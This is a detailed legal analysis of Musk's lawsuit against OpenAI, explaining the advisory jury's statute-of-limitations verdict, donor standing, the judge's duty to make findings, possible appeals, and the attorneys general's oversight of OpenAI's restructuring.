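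In California, only the attorney general could sue to enforce a charitable trust for a long time. In *Holt v. College of Osteopathic Physicians and Surgeons* (1964), the state Supreme Court extended the right to people with a "special interest" in the trust, such as its trustees. In 2005 a California appeals court let a donor sue UCLA's foundation over an endowed chair in heart and chest surgery that the university had failed to fill as agreed. The Restatement of Trusts, a summary of the law that courts often follow, once excluded donors who had no special interest of their own, but its third edition includes donors among those who may sue.

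OpenAI argued that California had never adopted that change. The judge replied that courts throughout the state rely on the newer edition. In her 2025 footnote, she had more cautiously referred only to a "modern trend", which suggests the point is less settled than the later order implies.

Musk gave much of the money through donor-advised funds, and OpenAI also argued that a donor who gives up ownership of the money cannot sue. It relied on *Pinkert v. Schwab Charitable Fund* (2022), in which a donor sued over the fees his fund charged. The Ninth Circuit had ruled against that donor on the narrower ground that he had kept no right to advise on the money that paid the fees. The judge found that OpenAI had read the case too broadly. Musk was suing the charity that received the money, not the fund, over the terms of the gift, and the funds had sent the money where he advised.

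Musk's agreements with the funds described his contributions as "unconditional and irrevocable", yet he claims that the same money reached OpenAI with conditions attached. The judge reasoned, largely on practical grounds, that if giving through an intermediary ended a donor's right to sue, a large share of charitable trusts would lose a possible enforcer.

The US District Court for the Northern District of California found a genuine dispute over whether Musk had attached the two conditions he claimed to his support, on open source and nonprofit status, and left the question for trial. OpenAI argued that he had simply supported an organization whose mission he liked.

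The judge rejected OpenAI's argument that a donor whose wishes match the charity's existing mission must add some further condition to create a trust. She found no support for it in the case law. In her January example, a gift to a hospital "to support medical research" can create a trust even though research is already part of the hospital's work. The example she later gave the jury was stricter because it mentioned a particular disease, so Musk might have had an easier time under the January wording.

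### Why the verdict neither convicts nor clears OpenAI

By then the court had decided that Musk could sue and had enough evidence for a trial, but not whether OpenAI had made him a binding commitment or broken one.

The verdict left the merits undecided, but some reports make it sound as if the jury ruled on them. MLex's *Jury in Musk, OpenAI trial files verdict form with US court* (2026) correctly reports that the jury answered two of the eight questions, but then describes the verdict as finding that OpenAI, Altman and Brockman "did not breach" the trust, a question the jurors skipped. Many other outlets wrote that the jury had found the defendants "not liable". This describes the result accurately, since a defendant owes nothing on a late claim, but a reader could easily take it for an acquittal.

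The jury also did not find that OpenAI had breached a trust before August 2021, although the time to sue cannot start before there is a breach. To decide timing, jurors take the claim as the plaintiff describes it and ask when he could have brought it. If a patient sues a surgeon 10 years after an operation, a court can establish when the operation took place and dismiss the case without deciding whether the surgeon was careless.

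OpenAI's defenders can also point out that the attorneys general of California and Delaware looked into the restructuring around October 2025 and neither objected. The judge kept those decisions from the jury because nobody from either office would testify, so Musk's lawyers would have had no witness to cross-examine about them. She noted that, by its own terms, OpenAI's agreement with California has "no impact on any other case". The decisions are some evidence that the regulators found the 2025 restructuring acceptable, but neither office was ruling on what Musk had been promised in 2015 or 2017.

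The University of Western Australia commentary on the case puts the limit well, calling such a verdict "a statement about timing, not purpose".

### "Calendar technicality" or "substantive" decision

Musk called the outcome a "calendar technicality". Savitt, OpenAI's lead trial lawyer, said it was "not a technical decision" but "a substantive one", and that the jury had found Musk's stories untrue.

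Musk is right that nobody ruled on his accusation, but the likely dates don't fit the word "technicality", which suggests a slip unrelated to the dispute, such as filing a form a day late. If the three years he had to bring the trust claim began with the announcement of the for-profit in March 2019, they ended in March 2022, well over two years before he sued. If they began with his own post about Microsoft in September 2020, he was more than 10 months late, and even the state suit he later withdrew came five months too late. To answer Question 1, the jurors also had to look beyond the dates and decide what Musk knew, or should have known, about the conduct he was suing over.

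Savitt is therefore right that the jury decided a question of fact on the evidence. His colleague Sarah Eddy went further in The American Lawyer, saying that the timing defense "largely overlapped" with the defense on the merits. OpenAI argued in both defenses that Musk had known for years that the mission would need billions of dollars and had himself pushed for a for-profit under his control, and Eddy said the jury agreed.

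The evidence on timing overlapped with the evidence on the merits, but a finding on timing did not settle the merits. If Musk knew about the for-profit plans early, it may be that nobody had promised him anything different, so there was no breach. Or he may have seen the promise being broken and done nothing, in which case there was a breach and he sued too late. A juror could hold either view and check the same box. For Microsoft, the evidence overlapped even less. Jurata said Microsoft's timing case came down to one tweet. That tweet has no bearing on whether Microsoft knew of conditions on Musk's gifts.

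Savitt's claim about Musk's stories is partly right. Musk testified that he had no basis for suing before 2023 and that Altman's reassurances had satisfied him. If the jurors had believed all of this and thought it reasonable, they should have answered "no", so they must have rejected some of it. But they could have believed his account of his own state of mind and still ruled against him for failing to investigate.

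The question that mattered most to OpenAI's reputation was whether Altman and Brockman made Musk false promises in 2017 and 2018. The verdict form did not include it because Musk had dropped his fraud claims before trial, and the jurors skipped the questions that came closest to it. Savitt told The American Lawyer that only Musk had testified to such promises and that every other witness on the subject contradicted him. That may be a good reason to doubt Musk, although Brockman's private notes give some reason to believe him.

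Savitt also said that Musk had "neither the standing nor a legal or factual basis" to put OpenAI's loyalty to its mission on trial. But the judge had twice ruled that Musk had standing, and she had found enough evidence to send the trust claim to a jury.

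## Turning an advisory verdict into a judgment

The jury's two answers had no legal force until Judge Gonzalez Rogers adopted them, because she was the finder of fact and the jurors only advised her.

### Why the jury could only advise

The Seventh Amendment to the US Constitution preserves the right to a jury in "suits at common law". The phrase goes back to a division between English courts. The law courts used juries and mostly awarded damages (money to make up for a loss). The Court of Chancery sat without a jury and applied a separate body of rules called equity. It enforced trusts, ordered people to do or undo things, and made disloyal trustees hand over their profits.

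American federal courts merged law and equity in 1938, but the right to a jury still covers only legal claims, not equitable ones. To classify a claim, a judge asks which court would have heard a similar one in the eighteenth century and, more importantly, what remedy the plaintiff wants.

Musk's trust claim is equitable in both its history and the remedies he sought. Courts of chancery had enforced charitable trusts for centuries, and Musk wanted the judge to remove Altman and Brockman, undo the restructuring and make the defendants give up their gains. His claim that Microsoft helped with the same breach is equitable for the same reasons.

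Unjust enrichment is harder to classify, because the old law courts heard many suits over money that a defendant had no right to keep. In *Great-West v. Knudson* (2002), the US Supreme Court said that a demand for a sum from the defendant's general funds is usually legal, while a demand for particular property, or for the profits made from it, is usually equitable. Musk could have argued for a binding jury verdict on this claim if he had asked for his $38 million back. He asked instead for the defendants' profits, and from April 2026 he wanted them paid to OpenAI's nonprofit.

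Fraud is a legal claim when the plaintiff seeks damages, so the fraud claims could have given Musk a binding jury verdict. Under *Beacon Theatres v. Westover* (1959), when legal and equitable claims in one lawsuit depend on the same facts, the jury normally decides the legal claims first and the judge must follow its findings. A binding verdict on when Musk discovered the alleged deception could therefore have limited the judge's findings on the trust claim.

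Musk accepted an advisory jury on April 16, eight days before the judge let him drop his fraud claims. His change of remedies earlier that month probably did more to make the jury advisory than dropping those claims did, because a suit in which he sought nothing for himself was hard to describe as one for damages.

Rule 39(c) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure applies when there is no right to a jury trial. It lets the judge "try any issue with an advisory jury", even if neither side asks for one. If the parties consent, she can instead give the jury's verdict the same force as in an ordinary jury trial. Musk, OpenAI and Microsoft agreed to an advisory jury.

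| | Binding jury | Advisory jury |
|---|---|---|
| Who finds the facts | The jury | The judge |
| When the judge may depart from the verdict | Only on limited grounds, such as a lack of evidence on which a reasonable jury could have reached it | Whenever the evidence persuades her otherwise |
| Whether the judge must make findings of her own | No | Yes, under Rule 52(a) |

### How the judge came to split the trial

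At first, the judge planned to hold the trial in one stage. On March 16, 2026, she wrote in *Pretrial Order No. 1* of the US District Court for the Northern District of California that she would "not bifurcate the trial". She gave Musk and the OpenAI defendants 24 hours each to present their cases on liability, and Microsoft eight. She thought punitive damages unlikely.

Then Musk revised the remedies he wanted. Daily Journal's *Judge closes Musk-OpenAI hearing, signals possible split trial ahead* (2026) reports that by April 14 the judge was considering splitting the trial, and the defendants were warning that Musk's changes disrupted their preparation. On April 16 the parties told her they had "no objection" to dividing liability from remedies. She ordered the split late the next day, ten days before jury selection. Daily Journal's *Musk's case against OpenAI to proceed in bifurcated trial*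 (2026) reports that the jurors would only advise, and the judge would decide the main financial questions herself.

Press accounts of the agreement conflict on whether the jury would advise on liability or remedies. The summary in MLex's *Musk, OpenAI, Microsoft agree to bifurcate looming US trial on for-profit conversion* (2026) says remedies. Berg reports that it was liability, and the way the judge ran the trial supports this. She held the remedies stage, which began on May 18, without the jury present, according to Daily Journal's *Remedies phase in OpenAI charitable trust trial begins Monday* (2026).

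The jury had no part in remedies, so the judge could start on them while it deliberated. The early start would have saved time if Musk had won. The jurors began deliberating at 8:30 that morning. At 10:23 the courtroom deputy handed the judge a note, and she announced, "We have a verdict", Michigan Public reports.

### What she said about following the jury

Reports differ on how firmly the judge had committed beforehand to accepting the jury's verdict. Local News Matters wrote before the verdict that she did not have to follow the jury but had said she was likely to. The news aggregator Particle News reported that she would likely accept a finding that Musk had sued too late, and would then "direct a verdict" for the defendants. That term is loose here, since strictly it means taking a decision away from a binding jury. After the verdict, she said more firmly, "I've always said I would accept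 the jury's verdict."

A judge who expects to agree with an advisory jury can still change her mind. But if she promises to accept whatever it decides, she has in effect made its verdict binding, which Rule 39(c) allows only with the parties' consent.

Her other remarks on May 18 fit the weaker commitment better. Gold and Delouya's CNN report, *Musk loses case against OpenAI*, quotes her as confirming a "prior indication" that she would adopt the jury's answers as the court's findings. She then said there was "a substantial amount of evidence" for the finding, "which is why I was prepared to dismiss on the spot". If she had felt bound to follow the jury, she would not have needed to give the evidence as her reason. She had heard the same three weeks of testimony as the jurors and had probably formed a view of it before they returned their verdict.

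She also went further than the verdict by deciding the Microsoft claim herself, with no jury finding to adopt.

### "A substantial amount of evidence"

The judge's phrase resembles the name of a legal test, "substantial evidence," which judges and appeals courts in the Ninth Circuit use to review a jury's binding verdict. A verdict passes if a reasonable person could accept its conclusion based on the evidence, even if the same evidence could also support the opposite conclusion. The reviewing court does not ask whether it would have reached the same verdict.

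That test did not apply on May 18 because the judge had no binding verdict to review. She had to decide for herself what was more likely than not and which witnesses to believe.

Suppose a warehouse burns down. One employee testifies that the owner left a heater on, two others testify that he switched it off, and all three seem honest. If a jury with a binding verdict finds that he left it on, the finding passes the substantial evidence test, because one believable witness can be enough. If the jury is only advisory and the judge believes the other two employees, she must find that he switched it off, even if the jury disagrees.

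Taken literally, the judge's remark sounds as if she was reviewing the jury's decision instead of making her own. She said the evidence supported "the jury's finding" and did not say that it had persuaded her. It would be unfair to read too much into a few spoken sentences, particularly as she had just adopted the findings as the court's own. Musk also had the burden of proving his own ignorance, so to rule against him on that question, she only had to be unpersuaded. Still, a lawyer for Musk could use her wording to argue that she had deferred to the jury when she should have decided for herself.

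### What Rule 52(a) requires

Rule 52(a) requires a court that tries a case with an advisory jury to "find the facts specially and state its conclusions of law separately". The same requirement applies to a trial without a jury, and there is no exception for a judge who agrees with the jurors.

A judge may state her findings aloud in court after the evidence closes, as long as they go on the record, or put them in a written opinion or memorandum. Gonzalez Rogers could therefore rule from the bench, and ruling quickly did not break the rule. Whether she complied with it depends on whether she gave enough reasons.

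A judge has to explain which facts she found and how they led to the result, so that the parties and an appeals court can follow her reasoning. The jury's answers in this case did not include that explanation. A "yes" on Question 1 does not show which event started the limitations period, or whether Musk actually suspected a wrong or merely should have. If the judge adopted that answer alone, her finding would have the same gaps.

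The judge's findings could be brief. For the trust claim, she could find that the breach Musk alleged was complete by September 2020, when he wrote that Microsoft had captured OpenAI. She could also find that Altman's later reassurance would not have satisfied a reasonable donor, so the three-year limitations period ended in September 2023. Or she could rely on the 2019 announcement and explain why it gave Musk reason to investigate. She would also have to address his argument that the breach did not happen until 2023.

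The judge would need to make a separate finding on unjust enrichment because that claim had a different cutoff date. She would also need to explain why a late claim against OpenAI defeats the claim against Microsoft, its alleged accomplice. The simplest course would be to find that Musk sued Microsoft too late as well.

The remarks reporters quoted from May 18 contain none of this detail. Law360 reports that the judge told the parties she would issue a brief written ruling on the dismissal. News coverage in the days after the verdict mentioned that promise but not the ruling itself, so it doesn't establish whether or when she issued one, or whether she met the requirements of Rule 52(a). A brief ruling could meet them if it gave her reasons on each claim, but one that only repeated her adoption of the verdict would be open to challenge. Appeals courts sometimes excuse missing findings when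 the reasons are clear from the record. Otherwise, they can send the case back for the judge to supply the findings.

After announcing a dismissal in court, the court must still enter a judgment, which Rule 58 generally requires to be in a separate document. Because phase two of the lawsuit was still pending, a ruling on the phase one claims would not normally be final unless the judge expressly made it so under Rule 54(b).

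### The judge could have gone further than the jury

The verdict form kept the jurors from reaching the merits, but the judge, as the finder of fact, could still have added findings on whether Musk's gifts created a charitable trust and whether OpenAI breached it. Trial judges often make such alternative findings so that if an appeals court rejects the main ground for a decision, it can consider another without a new trial.

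She had no duty to rule on the merits, since a late claim fails whatever its merits, and there were good reasons not to. Such a ruling would have been unnecessary to the result and would have damaged one side's reputation whichever way it went. She would also have lost much of the benefit of having a jury, because she would have had no verdict to guide her on those questions.

But her restraint fits awkwardly with the purpose she gave for the trial. WIRED's *Elon Musk Loses Landmark Lawsuit Against OpenAI* reports that she told the lawyers after the verdict, "I thought it was an important issue to be tried", and said that a trial would "bring clarity". The trial made a great deal public, including Brockman's notes and the founders' emails. She did not rule on what those documents meant for OpenAI's obligations, although she had heard all the evidence on liability and had the power to do so.

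### Was the jury a "fig leaf"?

Musk attacked the judge on X the same day, calling her a "terrible activist Oakland judge, who simply used the jury as a fig leaf", as quoted in The Philadelphia Inquirer's *OpenAI avoided a costly court loss to Elon Musk* (2026). He added that she had given out "a free license to loot charities if you can keep the looting quiet".

The charge has some basis in the law, because the decision was legally the judge's alone. Headlines about a unanimous jury made that easy to forget. According to WIRED, she also questioned Musk's motives throughout the trial. With the jury out of the room, she called the trial "a gigantic irony", because Musk was building a for-profit AI company while warning of the dangers of OpenAI's for-profit structure.

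Musk's supporters can also object to how she selected the jury. Several jurors had expressed unfavorable views of him before she seated them. Bloomberg Government's *Musk v. Altman Jurors ‘Rose Up to the Plate,’ Judge Seats Nine* (2026) reports that she removed one prospective juror, who said he could not put aside his feelings about Musk, but refused other requests from both sides to strike people for bias. "The reality is that people don't like him," she said of Musk, adding that many people don't like Altman either. Nine people with no opinion of Musk would have been hard to find in the San Francisco Bay Area, and the jurors she kept had said they could be fair.

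The history of the case counts strongly against the charge. A judge who wanted cover for a decision she had already made would have taken a large risk by seeking a public verdict from nine jurors. If they had found the claims timely, she would have had to accept a result she did not want or explain why she was overruling them. Before trial, she had also twice refused OpenAI's requests to dismiss claims as late. Musk had also agreed to the arrangement he was now complaining about.

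His "free license" remark misdescribes the ruling. The discovery rule still protects donors who have no reason to suspect a hidden wrong, and Musk lost because he failed to show that he was one of them. WIRED points out that the ruling sets no formal precedent, so other judges would not have to follow it.

### What an advisory jury adds

Shari Diamond, a Northwestern University law professor who studies juries, sees clear advantages for the legitimacy of the outcome. She told Bloomberg Law (*Rare Advisory Jury May Complicate Musk Appeal*, 2026) that advisory juries are rare and that their verdicts technically have "no standing" with a higher court. An appeals court would review the judge's findings, not the jury's.

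Legitimacy mattered here because two famous and widely disliked men were fighting over one of the world's most valuable companies, and the loser was likely to blame the judge. It is harder to attribute the result to one person's politics when nine citizens heard the same evidence and reached the same conclusion, though Musk's posts suggest that this protection has limits.

The jury's advice may also have improved the decision. In Gulf News' *Case adds to recent legal setbacks and settlements for mega-billionaire*, Carl Tobias, a law professor at the University of Richmond, called the outcome "a very fact-based decision" and said that courts trust juries to bring "community common sense" to such disputes. The timing question depended on what a reasonable person would have suspected after receiving the term sheet or reading the announcement. Nine people from different walks of life, including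 a nurse assistant, a retiree and a city government worker, may judge that better than one lawyer.

The jurors took copious notes, and the judge let them suggest questions for witnesses. She told the lawyers to work some of these questions into their examinations, but refused to let them respond to questions about AI safety because she did not consider it part of the case.

The jurors could not give the judge an explanation for their verdict. A judge deciding the case alone would have had to set out from the start which evidence she believed and when Musk's time to sue began. The jury gave the public a quick, unanimous answer, but the public still needed the judge to explain it.

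## Challenging the ruling and reopening the question of the mission

On the day of the verdict, Musk posted that he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit because "creating a precedent to loot charities" would be highly destructive, according to the Washington Examiner's *Musk vows to appeal after losing case against OpenAI*. Michigan Public reports that his lawyer, Marc Toberoff, described the next step as "appeal". News coverage over the next three months describes an appeal in preparation but mentions no brief and no notice of appeal, the document that begins an appeal. As of December 2026, it is uncertain whether an appeal is pending.

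Two other appeals to the Ninth Circuit are easy to mistake for this one, but neither concerns OpenAI's mission. In July 2026 Musk's company xAI appealed the dismissal of a separate suit accusing OpenAI of taking trade secrets, according to MLex's *xAI appealing dismissal of trade-secret lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026). In August Musk appealed in a case brought by former Twitter investors, as Mealey's' *Elon Musk Appeals Order Mostly Upholding Verdict In Stock-Price Manipulation Case* (2026) reports.

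### Why an appeal may have to wait

Federal appeals courts generally hear appeals only from final decisions, which end the whole lawsuit in the trial court. The May dismissal ended phase one, but Musk's competition claims and OpenAI's counterclaims were still open. Under Rule 54(b) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, a ruling on some claims in a lawsuit does not end the case for any of them, and the judge may revise that ruling until she has decided the rest.

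Under an exception in the same rule, the judge can enter a final judgment on the finished claims if she "expressly determines that there is no just reason for delay". Musk would then have 30 days to file his notice of appeal, and would normally lose the right to appeal those claims if he missed the deadline.

In *Curtiss-Wright v. General Electric* (1980), the US Supreme Court told judges to consider whether the finished claims are separable from the rest and whether an appeals court might have to decide the same issue twice. That favors Musk, because what he knew by 2021 has little to do with whether OpenAI and Microsoft harmed competition. But the Ninth Circuit says separate judgments on finished claims should be reserved for unusual cases, and in *Wood v. GCC Bend* (2005) it refused to hear an appeal when the remaining claims rested on overlapping facts. OpenAI's counterclaims involve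 some of the same history between the founders as the finished claims. A separate judgment would still be defensible here, since the judge had already divided the lawsuit along these lines.

Without one, Musk could wait a long time. In March 2025, Law360's *Musk Fails To Block OpenAI From Turning Into For-Profit Entity* reported that the whole case was unlikely to be ready for trial until 2027 or 2028. Abandoning his remaining claims would not end the wait, because OpenAI's counterclaims would keep the lawsuit open.

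Federal law also allows an immediate appeal from an order refusing an injunction, and Musk had asked for several injunctions. But when a ruling has the effect of refusing an injunction without expressly doing so, as a dismissal does, the Supreme Court requires the person appealing to show that waiting to appeal would cause serious harm. Musk would struggle to show that now because OpenAI completed its restructuring in October 2025.

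In an order on July 1, 2026, the judge sent to mediation, among other things, "all claims that have not reached Final Judgment", according to MLex's *US judge appoints mediator for antitrust claims in Musk dispute against OpenAI* (2026). The phrase would make sense if she had already entered final judgment on the phase one claims, but lawyers also use such wording as a catch-all, so it does not settle whether she had.

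### Phase two after the verdict

The mediator is R. David Proctor, a former chief judge of the federal trial court in northern Alabama. According to FedArb (2026), the dispute resolution firm he joined that month, Judge Gonzalez Rogers also "conditionally" appointed him special master. A special master manages parts of a lawsuit for the judge, such as disputes over evidence. Presumably he would do that work if the talks failed.

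On July 10, *Musk turns to antitrust claims over OpenAI-Microsoft alliance after charity loss* (Swift and Wilts, 2026) reported that Musk had won an order that "could lead to" his antitrust claims being considered. This may have been the mediation order or a separate one, but either way it was a modest win. The judge had put those claims on hold in April 2025, according to Law360's *OpenAI And Musk Get 2026 Trial Date, Likely Sans Microsoft*. Taking them up again would not mean she thought they were strong.

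Her comments so far suggest that she does not. One of the claims is that OpenAI pressed investors not to fund rivals such as xAI. In March 2025, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California refused a request from Musk, xAI and Shivon Zilis to stop this and other practices before trial. The judge threw out Musk's racketeering claims that August, MLex reports. After the verdict, she said the trial had shown that "there is a lot of competition in this particular industry" (Swift, 2026, *Following OpenAI win over Musk, doubts remain about US antitrust claims*).

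That remark is awkward for Musk because most antitrust claims require proof of harm to competition, not just to one competitor. It does not decide the matter, since companies can make an illegal agreement even in a crowded market. The statute of limitations defense that won phase one will be of little use in phase two, because plaintiffs have four years to sue for damages under federal antitrust law, and Musk launched xAI only in 2023, the year before he added the antitrust claims.

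In its counterclaims, OpenAI accuses Musk of a "years-long harassment campaign" in court and in the media to help xAI, and alleges that his 2025 bid for the nonprofit's assets was a sham. The judge refused to dismiss the counterclaims in August 2025, according to Bloomberg Law's *Musk Loses Court Bid to Dismiss OpenAI’s Harassment Claim* (2025). In his answer, filed on August 10, 2026, Musk responded to 127 allegations, denied having been "incensed" when he left the board in 2018, and pleaded unclean hands, according to MLex's *Musk replies to Altman's US counterclaims about OpenAI breakup, other disputes* (2026). OpenAI had used the same defense against him in phase one.

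Phase two is unlikely to settle whether OpenAI betrayed its mission, because whether a company betrayed its donors is a separate question from whether it harmed a competitor. Musk might raise the founders' promises in his unclean hands defense, but he would have to connect them to the conduct OpenAI is suing over. In the *Second Amended Complaint*, he reserved the right to update his allegations at the start of phase two to match the evidence. He could use this right to add facts to the competition claims, but not to revive claims the judge has dismissed.

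If Proctor's mediation succeeds, Musk and OpenAI could settle everything, including any appeal. In that case no court would rule on the mission in this lawsuit.

### How an appeals court would review the dismissal

An appeals court reads the trial record and the lawyers' briefs but hears no witnesses. It checks some kinds of decisions more closely than others.

Under Rule 52(a)(6), the appeals court must leave the trial judge's findings of fact alone unless they are "clearly erroneous", and it must take into account that the judge saw the witnesses. In *Anderson v. Bessemer City* (1985), the Supreme Court held that when the evidence permits two views, a judge who chooses one of them has not clearly erred. An appeals court may therefore have to uphold a finding it would not have made itself.

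An appeals court decides questions of law without deferring to the trial judge. These include what "reason to discover" means and whether a later breach starts its own limitations period.

The ruling against Musk was mostly about facts. After the verdict, the judge suggested that this would make an appeal hard to win, Fortune (2026) reports. She was assessing an appeal of her own decision, but her prediction is sound. Musk's best chance is to show that she applied the wrong legal test to those facts.

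In an ordinary jury trial, a wrong instruction can be enough to overturn the verdict. Here the jury was advisory and the judge made the decision, so a wrong instruction matters only if she made the same mistake herself. Musk could argue that she did, since she wrote the instructions and then adopted the jury's answers. If she gave few reasons of her own, the instructions would be the best evidence of the law she applied.

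### The arguments open to Musk

Musk could argue that he discovered his claims only in late 2022 or 2023, but this is a question of fact on which he would almost certainly lose. His September 2020 post about Microsoft is enough to make the judge's view permissible. His testimony does not help much either, because a person who is partway to realizing that someone has misused his gift usually has reason to investigate. The Ringer (2026) describes him telling the jury that he slowly realized what was happening in three "phases", the third starting around 2022.

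An appeals court would also defer to the judge on whether to believe Musk. The Ringer quotes a tally of 150 to 200 times that witnesses said they did not remember something, nearly all of them on Musk's side. The tally is a crude measure, because people forget what happened in 2018, but it indicates how hard it would be for Musk to show from a transcript that the judge should have trusted his memory.

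Musk could not avoid this by citing the judge's January 2026 finding that the same question was open to genuine dispute. After a full trial, appeals courts review the evidence from the trial and do not revisit whether the earlier evidence justified holding one.

An appeals court would review a challenge to the wording of the discovery rule afresh. The judge appears to have made Musk meet both alternatives in California's model instruction, when either should have been enough. If that was an error, it probably did not change the result. Once Musk knew suspicious facts, he could win only by showing that an investigation would have been useless, but he could have learned a good deal by reading the term sheet and asking how high the profit cap was.

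Musk's most promising argument is continuous accrual, under which Microsoft's January 2023 investment would be a separate breach and his suit over it would be timely. Whether California law applies that doctrine to a charity's duty to respect a gift is a legal question. If the judge assumed that the first breach started the clock for all later ones, an appeals court could find that she was wrong without disturbing her findings about what Musk knew.

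To rely on continuous accrual on appeal, Musk needs to have raised it at trial, since appeals courts rarely consider a theory that the trial judge had no chance to rule on. His argument that the breach was not complete until 2023 is similar, but it assumes a single breach, and continuous accrual requires at least two. He would also have to show that the 2023 deal was more than a consequence of the 2019 restructuring, which is partly a question of fact.

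Musk could also object if the judge never issued adequate written findings, and he might well win that point. But the same judge would then write the findings, and she would be unlikely to change her decision.

The dismissal of the Microsoft claim is more open to legal challenge, because the judge ruled without a jury finding that the claim was filed too late. But Musk would gain little by winning this point alone, since the judge could make that finding herself on the same evidence.

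OpenAI could also defend the judgment on grounds that the trial judge rejected. The most important is that Musk, as a donor, lacked standing to sue. The California Supreme Court has not directly ruled that donors may sue, and the Ninth Circuit would review the trial judge's holding without deferring to her. The Ninth Circuit could also ask the California Supreme Court to decide the question. If that court ruled against donors, Musk would lose even if he had sued in time.

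### What a reversal would lead to

If Musk won his appeal, the Ninth Circuit would send the case back to the trial court, where six of the eight questions on the verdict form are still unanswered. If the appeals court reversed only because of the 2023 deal, Musk might be limited to that breach and whatever OpenAI and its founders gained from it.

The judge might not need a second trial, since she could make findings from the existing record on whether a trust existed and whether OpenAI breached it. She could also reopen the evidence or seat another advisory jury. OpenAI could still rely on laches and unclean hands.

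Remedies would be a further problem. In the *Plaintiff's Amended Notice of Remedies* (2026), Musk set out the orders he would seek from the judge after a finding of liability. *'Constantly Shifting': Judge Rips Musk, OpenAI As Trial Nears* (Atkins, 2026) reported that, at a hearing on April 17, 2026, she doubted whether she had authority to grant the relief he wanted. The restructuring also becomes harder to undo each year, as more investors and employees buy or receive shares under it. The University of Western Australia commentary reported that OpenAI was preparing to go public at the end of 2026, at a valuation of up to $1 trillion.

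### The attorneys general

The attorneys general of California, where OpenAI is based, and Delaware, where its nonprofit is incorporated, are best placed to bring the mission question to court. A charity has no owners to oversee it, and the public it serves is too large a group to bring a lawsuit. State law assigns that oversight to the attorney general, who can demand records, sue a charity's directors and ask a judge to restore misused assets.

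California's attorney general also has much more time than Musk did. Section 12596 of the state's Government Code allows 10 years for a suit to enforce a charitable trust. The table compares this with the three years a donor would have if he knew of each event at once:

| Possible breach | Donor's deadline | California attorney general's deadline |
|---|---|---|
| For-profit subsidiary, March 2019 | March 2022 | March 2029 |
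| Microsoft's $10 billion investment, January 2023 | January 2026 | January 2033 |
| Restructuring, October 2025 | October 2028 | October 2035 |

So the delay that defeated Musk does not yet prevent California from suing over any of these events, though the state may not want to. When the attorney general's office refused to let Musk sue in the state's name, it said it did not see how his suit served the public interest. That refusal did not clear OpenAI of wrongdoing, since the office was still investigating the restructuring.

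In October 2025 both states let the restructuring go ahead, in return for commitments. California signed a memorandum of understanding with OpenAI, and Delaware issued a statement that it did not object. Between them they obtained these main terms:

- The nonprofit appoints the directors of the for-profit company and can remove them.
- On questions of safety and security, those directors must consider only the mission, and may not weigh shareholders' profits.
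- A safety committee of the nonprofit can require changes to a model or stop its release.
- The committee's chair sits on the nonprofit's board but not on the company's, and within a year at least one other nonprofit director had to be in the same position.
- OpenAI must tell the attorneys general in advance about significant changes to how it is governed.
- OpenAI stays in California.

These terms address part of what Musk complained about. They give the nonprofit legal control and put the mission ahead of profit in the area where a conflict could be most dangerous. But they do not require OpenAI to open-source its technology, and they let the company raise money from investors with no cap on their profits, which he objected to most.

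The safeguards' main weakness is that most of the nonprofit's directors may also sit on the company's board, so the people meant to oversee the company are largely the people who run it. The University of Western Australia commentary calls OpenAI "a profit-seeking enterprise with a charitable shareholder" and finds "significant deficiencies" in its safeguards. That seems a fair description of the incentives, though it gives little credit to the safety committee's power to stop a release. A good test of the safeguards would be whether the committee ever uses that power against the company's commercial interest.

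The commitments also depend on the two states for enforcement. If OpenAI broke one, either attorney general could act without proving what Altman told Musk in 2017. If California instead sued over the restructuring itself, OpenAI would answer that the state had examined the plan and let it proceed. That defense would be weaker if the state sued over the events of 2019 or 2023, or if it learned that OpenAI had withheld something important during the review.

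### Other possible plaintiffs

Another donor could sue, but would have to show that he attached a specific purpose to his gift. He would also need to act soon. Even a donor who first had reason to suspect a wrong in January 2023 ran out of time on the trust claim in January 2026. The trial made much of the evidence public, so donors will find it hard to argue later that they had no reason to ask questions.

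The October 2025 restructuring gives donors, and possibly Musk, a more recent event to sue over. The Supreme Court held in *Lucky Brand v. Marcel* (2020) that losing one lawsuit generally does not bar a claim based on events after that lawsuit began. But Musk asked the judge in this case to undo the restructuring, so OpenAI would argue that he had already had his chance to challenge it, and that it only continued what the company had started in 2019.

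Directors of the nonprofit can sue to protect its assets, though many of them approved the decisions they would be challenging. Under Delaware law, holders of at least 2% of the shares in the for-profit company, a public benefit corporation, can sue if its directors fail to balance profit against its public purpose. At OpenAI's valuation in May 2026, a 2% stake is worth about $17 billion. If the company lists its shares, the threshold will become 2% or $2 million worth of shares, whichever is less, so many more people could sue. Investors seldom bring suits that would reduce their profits, but a foundation or a group of employees might.

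Twelve former employees have also shown interest, filing a brief in April 2025 in support of Musk's argument that OpenAI had abandoned its nonprofit roots. Former employees who neither gave money nor hold enough shares would probably have to persuade an attorney general to sue or to let them sue in the state's name.

### Does the ruling make it easier to loot charities?

Musk's complaint about a "precedent" runs together two ways in which a court decision can affect later cases.

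A federal trial judge's rulings on the law are not binding precedent, so later courts do not have to follow them. Other judges in the same courthouse can disagree with them, and so can the same judge in a later case. California's state courts, which decide most disputes over charities there, do not have to follow any federal court's reading of state law.

Under a rule called issue preclusion, a final judgment can also stop people from arguing again about a fact the court decided. The rule applies to those who took part in the first lawsuit and a few others closely tied to them. In *Taylor v. Sturgell* (2008), the Supreme Court refused to extend it to someone merely because he wanted the same thing as the earlier plaintiff. So once the judgment is final, the finding could count against Musk in another case about when he knew or should have known of the alleged breach. It would not bind California,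 Delaware, or another donor, who received different emails and may never have posted about Microsoft.

A charity's lawyers can still cite the ruling as an example of how a court treats a donor who received documents but did not read them. Advisers to large donors will probably tell them to put their conditions in a signed agreement and to follow up on bad news within three years. This advice is sensible, but it favors donors who can afford lawyers.

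Musk has a better point about enforcement. If a donor sues too late, oversight of the charity falls mainly to the attorney general, an elected official with limited staff and many other duties who may have already accepted the change the donor objects to. California's 10-year period is only useful if the attorney general decides to sue. But this problem predates Musk's case, and the judge's ruling that donors have standing partly corrects it.

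An appeal could create the precedent that Musk says he wants to prevent. If the Ninth Circuit ruled against him in a published opinion, its reading of California's discovery rule would bind federal trial judges in nine western states until a California court showed it was mistaken. If it ruled that donors cannot sue at all, charities would have much more protection from donor lawsuits than the May verdict gave them.
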